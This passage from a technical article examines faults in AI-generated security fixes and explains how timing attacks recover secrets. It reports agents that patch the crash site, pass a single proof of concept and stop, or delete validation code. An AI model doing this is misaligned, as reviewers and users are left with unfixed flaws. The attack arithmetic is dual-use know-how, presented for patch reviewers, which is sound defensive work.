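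A practical way to brief the model is to point it to a sound fix for the same kind of flaw, preferably in the same project. Agents sometimes find such a fix themselves. Pogorelec describes an agent in the Northwestern study that searched the project's history for a related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. The researchers noted that a human developer would do the same.

### Asking again

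Another attempt can start from the original code or from the model's last patch. Starting from the original code produces an independent patch, which does not inherit the last one's mistakes. The success rates within three tries measure this approach, but they apply in practice only if somebody can recognise the good patch among the three. Asking the model to improve its own patch over many rounds can make the code less secure, even if every request is about security.

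Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with ten pieces of C and Java code that they had checked for vulnerabilities. They gave each one to GPT-4o, asked for an improvement, and fed the result back for ten rounds. With four kinds of request, this gave 400 samples. No person corrected anything between rounds. By the end, the researchers had found 387 vulnerabilities:

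| Request | Vulnerabilities | Share that were cryptographic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 5.1% |
| Make it faster | 124 | 3.2% |
| "Make it better" | 67 | 4.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 21.1% |

Security requests added the fewest flaws but had the largest share of cryptographic ones, at 21.1% of 38 flaws compared with 5.1% of 158 for feature requests. Both work out to about eight cryptographic flaws, so the share is higher because security requests added far fewer flaws of other kinds. In these samples, Shukla and colleagues saw several problems relevant to anyone repairing a secret comparison. GPT-4o often replaced standard library calls with its own code, added unnecessary layers of encryption or validation, and used outdated methods.

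In the first round of one feature-focused chain, GPT-4o introduced a timing leak by adding a cache to a function that had validated login tokens securely. A cached answer usually comes back faster than a fresh check, so response times can reveal which tokens the server has recently seen. Later rounds added a risk of SQL injection and faulty fallback logic for multi-factor login.

The code had no known vulnerabilities at the start, so asking the model to improve its security could hardly lower the count. When the code does have a real vulnerability, asking for another attempt may produce a patch that fixes it.

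*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o on 24 small Python and Java programs. After ten rounds of requests to harden the code, a static analyser found more problems than at the start in 28.6% of the chains, compared with 52.8% for feature requests. Each kind of request had only 24 chains, so 28.6% is about seven. The analyser's warnings are also not confirmed vulnerabilities, and most such warnings in the study by Sajadi and colleagues were false alarms.

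GPT-4o dates from 2024, so both results are for an old model. Chen and colleagues also tested newer models, counting only critical and high-severity warnings across all four kinds of request. More such warnings appeared in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The stricter count explains some of the drop from GPT-4o's figures, so the results don't show how much the models improved. These newer models are also now more than a year old.

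Chen and colleagues then tried several safeguards with GPT-5-Nano and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, look for weakened defences that the analyser had missed. Without any safeguard, it found more of them at the end than at the start in 12.5% of chains. The share rose to 20.8% when the system rejected every version that raised a new warning, and to 22.9% when it required only that the tests pass. The researchers suspect that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted bolder rewrites, but they did not test this directly. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. The analyser raised no warning because the database query itself still followed a safe pattern.

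Their own system lists the functions, checks and interfaces that must be kept, and rejects any version that removes an essential one. It also limits the size of each change and returns to the last accepted version after repeated failures. The full system reduced the share of chains with weakened defences to 2.1%. When the system gave the model the reasons earlier versions had failed, 52.7% of retries after a rejection succeeded, compared with 23.2% without this information.

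A request for another attempt should contain new evidence, such as an input that still gets through, a code path the patch missed or a test that failed. "Make it more secure" doesn't identify a flaw to correct and may lead the model to change code that was already sound. If the patch has the wrong design, it is better to return to the original code and correct the brief. Once the patch meets the stated conditions, asking for more general improvements only adds risk.

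### An example brief for a secret comparison

Suppose a Python web service accepts messages from a payment company. Each message carries a signature, which the service checks by computing the expected value with a shared key and comparing the two. An engineer has read the code and confirmed that the comparison can leak timing information. The names below are invented, but the brief covers what a model would need:

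> `verify_signature` in `payments/auth.py` compares the expected and received signatures using `==`, which can return at the first difference, so its running time may reveal how much of a guess is correct (CWE-208). `receive_payment` and `replay_payment` call this function, and `payments/legacy.py` contains a separate copy of the comparison. Before editing, search the whole project for other comparisons of signatures, tokens or password hashes, list each one, and explain whether it needs the same repair. Use `hmac.compare_digest` from the standard library, as `sessions/tokens.py` already does. Do not write your own comparison or add a cache. Keep the function's name, arguments and true-or-false result, as well as HMAC-SHA256, the current signature format and all existing validation. Accept every signature that is valid now, and return the same 401 response for a missing, malformed or incorrect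 one. Do not let any branch, log message or error reveal how much of a signature matched. If the check raises an error, refuse the message. Leave unrelated code alone. Run `pytest tests/payments tests/sessions` before and after the change. Add cases for a valid signature, an error in the first character, an error in the last character, a wrong length, an empty value, a missing value and non-ASCII text, and exercise every call site. Do not weaken or delete existing tests. If a test fails, report the input and the cause before you edit again.

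## Common faults to look for in a proposed fix

A reviewer usually sees a proposed fix as a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. In 1Password's trial, Mierczuk and colleagues found unrepaired code paths, fragile guards and subtle changes in behaviour. Models also replace sound components with weaker ones and copy flaws from nearby code. These faults usually leave some trace in the diff, but confirming them often requires reading code the patch didn't change.

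### A guard at the crash site

In C and C++ programs, a crash often happens far from the mistake that caused it. The AddressSanitizer tool detects invalid memory accesses and prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at that moment. If the function with the root cause has already finished, it does not appear in the trace.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, describe a case of this kind in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. mruby first compiles a Ruby program into bytecode, which a virtual machine then runs. The compiler and the virtual machine have to agree on how a call passes its arguments. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The vulnerability, CVE-2022-1276, came from a wrong constant in the compiler code that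 handles assignments:

1. When such a call includes a keyword argument, the keyword argument and the assigned value take up two places. Thirteen ordinary arguments therefore bring the total to 15, so the compiler sets its limit to 13.
2. The later line that decides whether to pack the arguments tests for 14 instead, and the compiler leaves them unpacked.
3. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and treats the first register as an array.
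4. That register holds an ordinary value. The virtual machine uses it as the address of an array and reads memory it should not. AddressSanitizer reports the crash here, in the virtual machine.

mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. A patching agent instead added a check in the virtual machine that the value really was an array. This stopped the reported crash, which happened when a program replaced part of a string. But other routines in the virtual machine also read arguments, and they got no such check, so a similar operation on an array still read out of bounds.

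The new check also fails when the first argument is a real array. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it held the whole argument list, and the program computes a wrong answer without reporting an error. The compiler still produces bad bytecode, but the crash that had exposed the mistake is gone.

Agents often make changes at the crash site. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, on SEC-bench, a collection of 300 known C and C++ vulnerabilities. Codex changed a function on the stack trace in 81% of its patches. In 92 cases, the developers had fixed the vulnerability outside the functions on the trace. For these cases, 64% of Codex's patches changed a function on the trace and still stopped the proof of concept.

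A change at the crash site can be correct. In most of the 300 cases the developers had also changed a function on the trace, and a flaw can sometimes be fixed correctly in more than one place. The 64% therefore gives a reviewer reason to look further, but it doesn't measure how often the fixes fail.

In a diff, this fault typically appears as a new condition that returns early or skips the operation just before the line that crashed, while the code that produced the bad value is unchanged. The reviewer should trace the value back to the line that first made it wrong, then check what else uses that value. If nobody can identify that line, there is little reason to believe the patch has removed the root cause.

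### Filtering input instead of removing the dangerous operation

A fix can block a malicious input but leave the operation that the input targets as dangerous as before. The Spring AI vulnerability described earlier, CVE-2026-22738, let an attacker without an account run code on the server. To fix it, both models in 1Password's trial often escaped selected characters instead of replacing the expression evaluator with a restricted one.

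An expression language usually offers several ways to write the same operation, so an attacker can get past a filter by finding one that it doesn't block. A restricted evaluator cannot perform the dangerous operations, however the attacker writes them. Spring already provides a restricted evaluation context, `SimpleEvaluationContext`, which excludes references to Java types and constructors.

Escaping is not always a poor fix, though. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that uses OpenAI's models to help find and repair flaws in open-source projects. A public list of its work (Trail of Bits, 2026, last updated 22 June) includes two changes to borp, a database library that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt maintains.

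One change escapes quote characters in the table and column names that borp inserts into database queries. This can be a complete fix, because the rules for quoting a name in SQL are short and fixed. In the other change, the developers removed `UpdateColumns`, a function that could reuse a stored update plan made for a different choice of columns. Deleting a feature is a legitimate repair when the maintainers decide they don't need it, but a model has no authority to make that decision for them.

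A filtering patch often adds a text replacement, a regular expression or a list of forbidden strings above a call but leaves the call itself unchanged. That call might run a shell command, evaluate an expression or build a query. The reviewer should assume that some hostile input gets past the filter and work out what the call would do with it. If an attacker could still run code, the patch needs a different design.

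### Only some paths repaired

Models in 1Password's trial often fixed the path used in the proof of concept but missed a parallel path. flyingpenguin points out that this finding comes from reading the patches, so it doesn't depend on the automatic grades.

A recent example may be a security patch for LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to connect their software to different AI models. In November 2026 the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reported that researchers at the security company TrendAI had bypassed the patch in less than a second. They had reported the original vulnerability and found that it was still exploitable after the update. The version history showed that the developers had used AI to write the patch. TrendAI also found 4,459 LiteLLM installations exposed to the internet. About 65% ran a version older than the patch, and those with the update were not fully protected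 either.

The magazine identifies the vulnerability as CVE-2026-42271 but doesn't explain how the bypass worked. The researchers may have found a path the fix didn't cover, or the new check may have been weak.

The original flaw shows how both could happen. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), LiteLLM let users preview a connection to a tool server before saving it. Two endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests, handled these previews. Both accepted a complete configuration, which could include a command, and ran that command on LiteLLM's machine. They checked that the user had a valid key but didn't check the user's role, so anyone with an ordinary employee's key could run any command on that machine.

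The fix in version 1.83.7 restricted both endpoints to administrators. A patch to only one of them would have left the same flaw in the other. Even a role check on both depends on the code that establishes who the user is. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai showed that an attacker could get past that code without a key by exploiting a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses. The release therefore also updated Starlette, which a reviewer who looked only at the two endpoints would have had no reason to check.

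The Patch the Planet list contains clearer examples of one mistake repeated in several places. Three freenginx reports describe code that frees memory or closes a connection but keeps a pointer to it, in mail authentication, the mail proxy and the compression code. In NATS, a messaging server, changes to security settings did not fully reach clients that were already connected. Two reports concern permissions and outside authorisation, and a third concerns the certificates that clients may use. By 22 June the NATS maintainers had merged fixes for the first two but not the fix for certificates. A fix for one of these settings can be correct and still leave the others unprotected.

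Mierczuk and colleagues used two Patch the Planet patches as a case study in the limits of AI-generated fixes, but the patches were not raw model output. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers from Trail of Bits reproduced the evidence for each flaw, discarded duplicates, and developed and submitted the patches, while the maintainers decided which to accept. By 22 June the maintainers had merged 37 of 64 pull requests. They had written at least nine of the 37 themselves in response to the programme's reports, so the figure isn't an acceptance rate for the programme's own patches. Maintainers' fixes need the same scrutiny, as the crash in freenginx showed.

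Evidence of a missed path is usually outside the diff. If the patch changes one endpoint or function, the reviewer can search the project for other code that performs the same operation and other callers that can reach it. A single fix at a point every path must pass through is easier to verify than a separate check on each path. If the patch adds separate checks, the reviewer needs a list of the paths to compare them with.

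### A sound component replaced by a weaker one

A patch can weaken security without changing a function's visible result. Suppose a program hashes passwords with Argon2, which is deliberately slow and memory-intensive, and a patch replaces it with SHA-256, a general-purpose hash designed to be fast. A test that creates an account and logs in still passes, because either function produces the same hash each time from the same password and stored salt. But attackers who steal the SHA-256 hashes can test password guesses far more quickly. Existing users may also be unable to log in because their stored hashes are in the old format, and a test that only creates new accounts will not reveal this.

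Sajadi and colleagues' study of ordinary bug fixes contains real examples, including OpenHands' Django patch and Llama's MD5 password check, both described earlier. Another OpenHands patch, for the Python testing tool pytest, contains code that uses Python's `marshal` module to pass a result from a child process to its parent through a file. The module's documentation warns against loading data from an untrusted source. Whether an attacker could exploit the code depends on who else can write to the file, but for simple results a plain data format such as JSON would avoid the risk.

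In this operation, the code that writes the data and the code that loads it are 31 lines apart. One static analyser, Semgrep, flagged the write, and another, Bandit, flagged the load. Neither line shows the whole problem, so a reviewer who finds one should follow the data to the other.

Llama 3.3 also added more flaws than the developers did in CWE-95 (running text as code) and CWE-502 (unsafe loading of stored objects). The developers' flaws included types that involve file permissions and temporary files. The comparison is rough because the developers added only 12 flaws. But CWE-95 and CWE-502 flaws both tend to arise when code uses a powerful general function where a narrower one would work.

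Substitutions of this kind often show up in changes to imports and function calls. A reviewer should ask why a patch removes a security library, reduces a cost setting, replaces a framework's function with new code, or adds calls to `eval`, `pickle`, `marshal` or a shell. The replacement has to provide every protection that the original did, including any that the tests don't cover.

### A flaw copied from surrounding code

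An agent usually reads a project's existing code before writing its own, which helps it follow the project's conventions but may also lead it to copy the project's vulnerabilities. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

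They built 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects. In each, they removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary protection, such as a check that an index stays inside its buffer, in only one of the two versions. The researchers then built the program and ran a proof of concept for the known flaw.

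On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. All five models wrote less secure code in that setting, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A second experiment used 96 tasks in which agents wrote a complete web application beside existing ones. Insecure neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4 points compared with no neighbours. This is not directly comparable to the 35.4-point figure, which compares insecure code with secure code. But the largest difference between secure and insecure neighbours was also smaller for web applications, at 12.5 points, than for the C and C++ tasks, at 49.0 points.

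Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the existing code matches the task. The web applications were independent of one another, while the C and C++ projects contained code that did nearly the same job. Neighbouring code also had little effect when its flaws could not occur in the new application.

Telling the agents to follow the existing style made them reproduce more vulnerabilities. Warning them about the existing code, or about security in general, reduced this copying but did not eliminate it. The agents also wrote better code when the code around it was secure, which supports the earlier advice to include a sound fix from the same project in the brief. Someone has to check that fix first, because an agent may copy its flaws.

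These agents wrote new code, so the figures don't measure how often security fixes contain copied flaws. But fixes carry the same risk, because a project with one missing check often has others like it. When new code in a diff closely resembles an existing function, the reviewer should inspect that function for the same weakness. If both are vulnerable, correcting only the patch leaves the vulnerable function for the next agent to copy.

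### Valid input rejected, or an allowlist turned into a denylist

A patch can stop an attack by refusing too much. Besides the patches that rejected valid input, 1Password found some that replaced an allowlist with a denylist. An allowlist accepts only what it names, while a denylist accepts everything except what it names. The change can look small, as in this invented check on uploaded files:

```python
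# Before: accept only known safe types
if file_type not in {"png", "jpeg"}:
    reject()

# After: refuse only known dangerous types
if file_type in {"exe", "php"}:
    reject()
```

The new version blocks the two dangerous types its author listed and accepts all others. The check now fails open, meaning that it grants access for unexpected input. Removing a single `not` can have the same effect.

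1Password counted patches that replaced an allowlist with a denylist among the 20.1% that fixed the vulnerability but altered unrelated behaviour. That classification may be too lenient, because a denylist can accept input that the allowlist rejected. Whether this creates a new vulnerability depends on what the program later does with the input.

A fix that rejects valid input is harder to spot because the new condition often looks like a sensible precaution. A patch might add a maximum length, require a field that used to be optional, or refuse unusual characters. The three lookup errors described earlier show why the reviewer has to know which values the program should accept.

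Some fixes remove functionality deliberately. The official fix for LiteLLM closed both preview endpoints to everyone except administrators, although only one kind of connection to them started a command. Other users therefore lost previews that started no command. That may have been sensible, because the restriction is simple to check and previewing servers is arguably an administrator's job. But it changes policy, so a maintainer should approve it explicitly.

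For each new condition in a diff, the reviewer can try to write down one legitimate input that it now rejects and one unexpected input that it still accepts. If it rejects a legitimate input, someone has to decide whether users can do without that input. If it accepts an unexpected one, the check fails open.

### Why models make these mistakes

Researchers have offered several explanations for these faults, and the best supported is that models copy from the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues changed only the security of that code, so the drop in secure solutions must have come from the change. When asked why they had written a vulnerable piece of code, the agents attributed it to another place in the project in 76.5% of cases. This also supports the copying explanation, but less strongly than the experiment does, because a model's explanation of its own output may be plausible without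 being the real reason.

A second explanation is that the crash report directs the model to the symptom. This fits the results from Shen and colleagues, whose agent often changed functions on the stack trace when the developers had fixed something else. They conclude that agents often skip the search for the cause. But a guard at the crash site is also one of the smallest changes that stops a crash, so an agent might choose it regardless of the trace. Giving agents the same vulnerabilities with and without the trace would help separate the two explanations.

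TrendAI blames the models' tendency to use common, well-documented fixes, which may stop a particular attack without removing the underlying vulnerability. The Spring AI patches fit this explanation, since escaping special characters is a standard fix for injection flaws. But the explanation is a conjecture, and one matching case cannot confirm it.

There is better evidence that models reproduce specific fixes from their training data. Shen and colleagues collected patches from Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands, and on average 25% were extremely similar to the developers' own. The agents produced a higher share of such patches than the underlying models did alone. The researchers suspect that an agent finds more of the relevant code, which helps the model recall the original fix.

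A patch that resembles the official fix wasn't necessarily memorized, however, because there are only so many ways to write a simple bounds check. In one of the examples, from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check as the developers in the same place, but it worded the error message differently and also changed a loop elsewhere. A memorized patch may still be good, but it can be bad if the official fix was itself incomplete. Shen and colleagues inspected developers' patches by hand and found that commits labelled as security fixes did not always remove the root cause.

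The remaining explanation is that an agent stops once its patch passes the available checks. Shen and colleagues show that those checks can accept a bad patch. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks, where a patch succeeded if it stopped a single proof of concept. The guard in mruby would pass such a test.

A stricter check can keep out a bad patch, but an agent that has to continue won't necessarily find the root cause. In the researchers' own, harder benchmark, results levelled off well before the agents reached their spending limit. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, stricter acceptance rules led to more weakened defences.

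Ignorance only partly explains these flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They knew enough to recognise many of these flaws but had not applied that knowledge while writing. The researchers asked only agents that had written vulnerable code, so the figure does not measure how often the same question would produce a false alarm about sound code.

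## How running time reveals secrets

A program with a timing leak refuses every wrong guess, as it should, but the time each refusal takes reveals something about the secret.

### Finding a token byte by byte

An ordinary comparison of two strings works from left to right and stops at the first difference, because nothing after that point can change the answer. This early exit saves time and is harmless for most strings. Kettle (2024), in *Listen to the whispers*, a talk on timing attacks against websites, illustrated the problem with a short Python function. A slightly fuller version looks like this:

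```python
def same(guess, secret):
    if len(guess) != len(secret):
        return False
    for a, b in zip(guess, secret):
        if a != b:
            return False
    return True
```

Suppose a server uses this function to check guesses against a token of 16 random bytes. An attacker can then find the token one byte at a time:

1. The attacker sends 256 guesses, one for each possible value of the first byte, with arbitrary bytes after it. The loop stops at the first byte for 255 of them. For the remaining guess it goes on to the second byte, so that refusal takes slightly longer.
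2. The attacker keeps the first byte from the slowest guess and repeats the process for the second byte, then the third, and so on.
3. The last byte needs no timing, because the server accepts the correct guess.

This takes at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 candidates. Without the leak, the attacker would have to search 2<sup>128</sup> possible tokens, a number with 39 digits. If the program stores the token as 32 hexadecimal characters, each character has only 16 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 16 × 32 = 512 candidates.

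The attack works only if the secret stays the same while the attacker guesses. A password-reset token that expires after an hour gives the attacker only that hour. The correct signature for a signed message, such as the payment notification in the example brief, depends on the message, so the attacker picks one forged message and works out its signature. This does not reveal the signing key, but the server will accept the forgery. If the signature also covers the time of sending and the server refuses old messages, the attacker has only a few minutes.

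Comparing hashes instead of secrets doesn't always prevent the leak. The MD5 password check that Llama 3.3 wrote compares the hash of the submitted password with a stored hash. An attacker can't choose the bytes of a hash directly, but without a secret salt, they can compute hashes offline and submit passwords whose hashes start with the bytes they want. Once they know the first few bytes of the stored hash, they can rule out nearly every word in a password dictionary offline.

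Real comparison routines are often more complicated than the loop above. In a reader's comment that news.securityops.co reposted, an anonymous researcher reported that one routine seemed to compare eight characters at once. An attacker would then have to guess all eight correctly before the running time changed, which is impractical for random bytes. The comment is weak evidence about any particular system, but many optimised libraries do compare data in blocks. Developers can't rely on block comparison for protection, because the block size may change with the language, library version, processor or string length.

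### How many measurements an attack needs

One slow response proves little, because a server's response time varies for many reasons besides the secret. An attacker has to repeat each guess and compare the average times.

Let Δ be the difference in running time that the attacker wants to detect, and σ the standard deviation of a single measurement, which describes how much the noise spreads the results. The average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To tell two candidates apart reliably, the attacker needs Δ to be several times larger than this, say z times:

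Δ = zσ√(2/n), which gives n = 2(zσ/Δ)².

The square makes small leaks very expensive to exploit. Halving the difference, or doubling the noise, quadruples the number of measurements.

The examples below use z = 3 and Kettle's estimate of 5 nanoseconds to compare one character. The other values are round numbers for illustration.

| Situation | Difference Δ | Noise σ | σ/Δ | Measurements per candidate |
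|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine, one character compared | 5 ns | 500 ns | 100 | 180,000 |
| Internet, a larger leak | 1 µs | 1 ms | 1,000 | 18 million |
| Internet, one character compared | 5 ns | 1 ms | 200,000 | 720 billion |
| Internet, slow password hash skipped | 100 ms | 1 ms | 0.01 | 1 |

An attacker on the same machine who can make 100,000 comparisons a second needs 1.8 seconds per candidate, or about two hours for all 4,096. Over the internet, at 1,000 requests a second, an attacker using the 1-microsecond leak needs five hours per candidate and more than two years for the whole token. With the 5-nanosecond leak, a single candidate would take almost 23 years.

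The formula is only a guide. With z = 3, a single wrong candidate rarely looks slower than the right one, but each byte has 255 wrong candidates. If the noise is normally distributed, at least one of them looks slower than the right one about 9% of the time. The attacker would usually notice the mistake, since no candidate for the next byte would stand out, and could go back. Using z = 5 nearly eliminates these mistakes but requires almost three times as many measurements.

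Attackers can often learn more by comparing the fastest responses than by comparing averages. Network and server delays mostly make responses slower, so the fastest ones contain the least noise. *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical* (Morgan and Morgan, 2015) describes the "box test", which compares the lower ends of two sets of measurements and ignores the slow responses that would distort an average. Kettle similarly compared the fastest quarter of each set of 30 measurements. Defenders can apply similar statistical tests to their own code.

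### What remote attacks have achieved

*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) traces timing attacks to Paul Kocher, who showed in 1996 that the time a computation takes can reveal the secret key it uses. At first, people mostly worried about slow devices such as smartcards. In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh extracted private keys from a web server that used OpenSSL, from another machine on the local network.

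Timing measurements are noisier over the internet than on a local network. In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009) filtered out much of the noise and could measure events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet, and to within 100 nanoseconds on a local network. Even 100 nanoseconds is 20 times the 5 nanoseconds that Kettle estimates for one character.

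In 2020, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, in *Timeless Timing Attacks*, found a way to remove the network's noise altogether. In their model, a response time R is the sum of the server's average processing time t, the average travel time b and a random variation J:

R = t + b + J.

For two requests x and y to the same server, b is the same, so x takes longer to return than y exactly when

t<sub>x</sub> − t<sub>y</sub> > J<sub>y</sub> − J<sub>x</sub>.

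The order of the two responses reliably shows which request took longer to process only if the difference in processing time is larger than the difference in random variation. The researchers removed most of that variation in two steps. First, they put both requests in the same network packet, which HTTP/2 allows, so that any delay on the way to the server affects both equally. Second, instead of measuring response times, they checked which response the server sent first. The sequence numbers in the responses show this even if the network delays or reorders them on the way back. The remaining noise comes from the server itself and from a small delay before it starts on the second request.

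With this method, Van Goethem and colleagues detected a difference of 100 nanoseconds from about 40,000 pairs of requests. With ordinary timing over the internet, they could detect nothing smaller than 10 microseconds, which is a hundred times larger. They also attacked EAP-pwd, a Wi-Fi login method, and guessed passwords from a dictionary with an 86% success rate. Researchers had thought EAP-pwd's timing leak was infeasible to exploit against a server.

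The timing difference from a single character, 5 nanoseconds, is still 20 times smaller than 100 nanoseconds. If the required number of pairs grows with the square, as in the formula above, the attacker needs about 16 million pairs per candidate. At 1,000 pairs a second, a 16-byte token would take about two years, and the same token in hexadecimal about three months. This extrapolation is rough, since nobody has shown that the method still works at such small differences. It does suggest that removing network noise makes the attack much more feasible, though still impractical, at least against a quiet server that allows billions of requests.

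Timing attacks are harder on live websites than on laboratory servers. Kettle, the director of research at the web security company PortSwigger, tried them on 30,000 live sites. One problem was that a server still has to decrypt one of the two requests first and tends to answer that one first, which can hide a small timing difference. Kettle solved this by sending most of both requests in advance and then completing them together with one tiny packet. The smallest difference Kettle had exploited fell from 30,000 microseconds to 200.

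That is still 40,000 times as long as it takes to compare one character. The attacks that worked on live sites exploited much larger differences, which revealed hidden parameters, injection flaws and misconfigured proxies. Kettle began the research with an attack on password-reset tokens and reported that it "went badly". In one later case, a 200-microsecond difference suggested that a hidden component, probably an error logger, was reading the server's responses, but Kettle found no way to exploit this.

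The newest technique uses the server's own clock. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, lets a server attach a timestamp to each packet it sends. In *Time and Time Again*, Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef (2026) subtract the timestamp on the packet that acknowledges a request from the timestamp on the response. The difference is the time the server spent on the request, without any network delay.

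These timestamps are in milliseconds or, on recent Linux systems with the right setting, microseconds, which is too coarse for very small leaks. The researchers therefore send many requests at once to a server that handles them one after another, and measure the total time. If the secret makes each request take slightly longer, the differences add up.

Compared with ordinary timing over a network, the method detected differences 5 to 33 times smaller and needed between a fifth and a fiftieth as many requests. Vanderlinden and colleagues estimate that 88.38% of the web servers they tested are potentially susceptible. These servers meet the technical requirements for the attack but don't necessarily have a secret-dependent operation to measure. The method also works with other TCP services, and the researchers reproduced attacks on OpenSSH, the file server ProFTPD and a TLS library. Because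 network noise no longer matters, an attacker can split the measurements among several machines, so limiting requests from each address offers less protection than it used to.

### Does a leaky comparison matter over a network?

Kettle's comment on the 5-nanosecond difference was "Good luck exploiting that", and he had good reason to be skeptical. None of the remote attacks described above recovered a token from an ordinary string comparison. Vanderlinden and colleagues note that researchers have reported relatively few timing attacks against popular services, and that faster processors make the differences smaller. According to *Time Trial* (2014), code auditors often flag timing flaws without really understanding whether anyone can exploit them.

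The small number of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because outside testers may miss some leaks. Vanderlinden and colleagues point out that noise makes these leaks hard to detect as well as hard to exploit.

People who take comparison leaks seriously can point to two decades of improving timing attacks. Kavanagh argues in *What is a Timing Attack?*, a guide for web developers, that network noise makes the signal harder to read but doesn't remove it. PortSwigger's news article *New hacking technique overcomes ‘network jitter’ issue* quotes Van Goethem as saying that remote timing attacks "will likely only get worse and are here to stay". But the best-known successes don't settle whether comparison leaks are a serious threat. Brumley and Boneh, for example, timed the arithmetic of a private-key operation, which takes far longer than comparing a byte.

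A stronger argument is that the attacker may be close to the target. They might rent a machine in the same data centre, control another program on the same server, or have physical access to a slow device that runs the same code. A library's author can't know where other people will use its comparison function.

For someone reviewing a patch, how easy a leak is to fix matters more than exactly how risky it is. Most languages have a standard function for comparing secrets safely, and using it usually takes one line. Showing that a leak is too small to exploit requires assumptions about the hardware, the library and the attacker's location, any of which may change later. It therefore makes sense to reject a new ordinary comparison of secrets even if nobody can demonstrate an attack. An old comparison nearby that might leak a timing difference of a few nanoseconds is a much weaker reason to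 delay an urgent fix for a flaw that lets attackers run code.

### Login code that skips the password hash

The code around a comparison can leak far more than the comparison itself. Sites hash passwords with deliberately slow functions, so checking one login often takes a tenth of a second or more. Many login functions hash the submitted password only if the account exists and otherwise refuse at once, so the delay reveals which usernames exist.

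An attacker can detect this difference with very few requests. It is 500 times the smallest difference that Kettle exploited on a live site, and about 20 million times the time it takes to compare one character. Replacing the comparison function wouldn't help, because the program never reaches the comparison when the account doesn't exist.

Kavanagh describes the same problem in password-reset pages. A site may show the same message for every email address but take longer to respond when the address belongs to a real account. Other shortcuts have a similar effect. In the experiment by Shukla and colleagues, GPT-4o added a token cache that made some checks faster than others. Kettle found that input that causes an error can make a server skip much of its work.

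A list of valid usernames isn't enough to log in, but it helps an attacker with targeted phishing and with credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from other sites. On a dating or medical site, the fact that someone has an account may also be sensitive.

Adding a random delay does little to hide this leak. A delay chosen evenly between 0 and 100 milliseconds has a standard deviation of about 29 milliseconds. By the formula, if the leak is 100 milliseconds, the attacker needs about two measurements per username instead of one. The usual solution is to do comparable work in both cases, for example by hashing a dummy password when the account doesn't exist.

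### The Django password check in SusVibes

SusVibes, a collection of Python tasks that Zhao and colleagues built, contains a leak of this type. To build it, they started with about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes and kept those from Python projects where the developers had changed the tests along with the code. For each fix, they went back to the version just before it, which still contained the vulnerability.

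An agent then deleted the whole feature around the flaw. A second agent, which was told not to mention security, wrote a request to build the missing feature. A third agent checked that the request covered every line of the developers' corrected version. If the request missed any, the process started again with a larger deletion. The first two agents worked from the vulnerable version so that the request wouldn't give away the fix.

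The researchers ran the tests on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the developers' corrected version had to pass both. Two hundred tasks met these conditions.

Five software engineers then examined the security tests, because a developer's test can depend on how that developer wrote the fix. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original code and that another 44.0% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. After revisions and a second check, 186 tasks remained.

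In one task, SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, had to write `verify_password()`, the Django function that checks a submitted password against a stored hash. Its version passed the functional tests, but it rejected the attempt immediately if no password was submitted or if the account had an unusable password. Django uses unusable passwords for accounts whose users shouldn't log in with a password, such as those who sign in through their company's system.

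Django already runs the password hasher once when a username doesn't exist, so a missing account is slow to refuse. With the agent's code, this precaution backfires for accounts with unusable passwords:

| Login attempt | Password hasher runs? | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Username doesn't exist | Yes, as a dummy | Slow |
| Account has an ordinary password, and the guess is wrong | Yes | Slow |
| Account has an unusable password | No | Fast |

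A fast refusal therefore reveals that the account exists. The leak exposes only accounts with unusable passwords, because refusing a login to an account with an ordinary password takes about as long as refusing one to a missing account. Zhao and colleagues describe the leak more broadly, as distinguishing existing users from non-existing ones.

The agent did this even though it had been reminded to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. Django's own developers had made the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues don't give a CVE number for the task, but the function, the file and the early return all match CVE-2024-39329. The patch in Django's *[5.1.x] Fixed CVE-2024-39329* removes two lines at the start of the function that made it return immediately if the password was missing or unusable. Michael Manfre wrote the fix in June 2024, and his *[4.2.x] Fixed CVE-2024-39329*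 makes the same change to an older version of Django, where the code was in `check_password()`.

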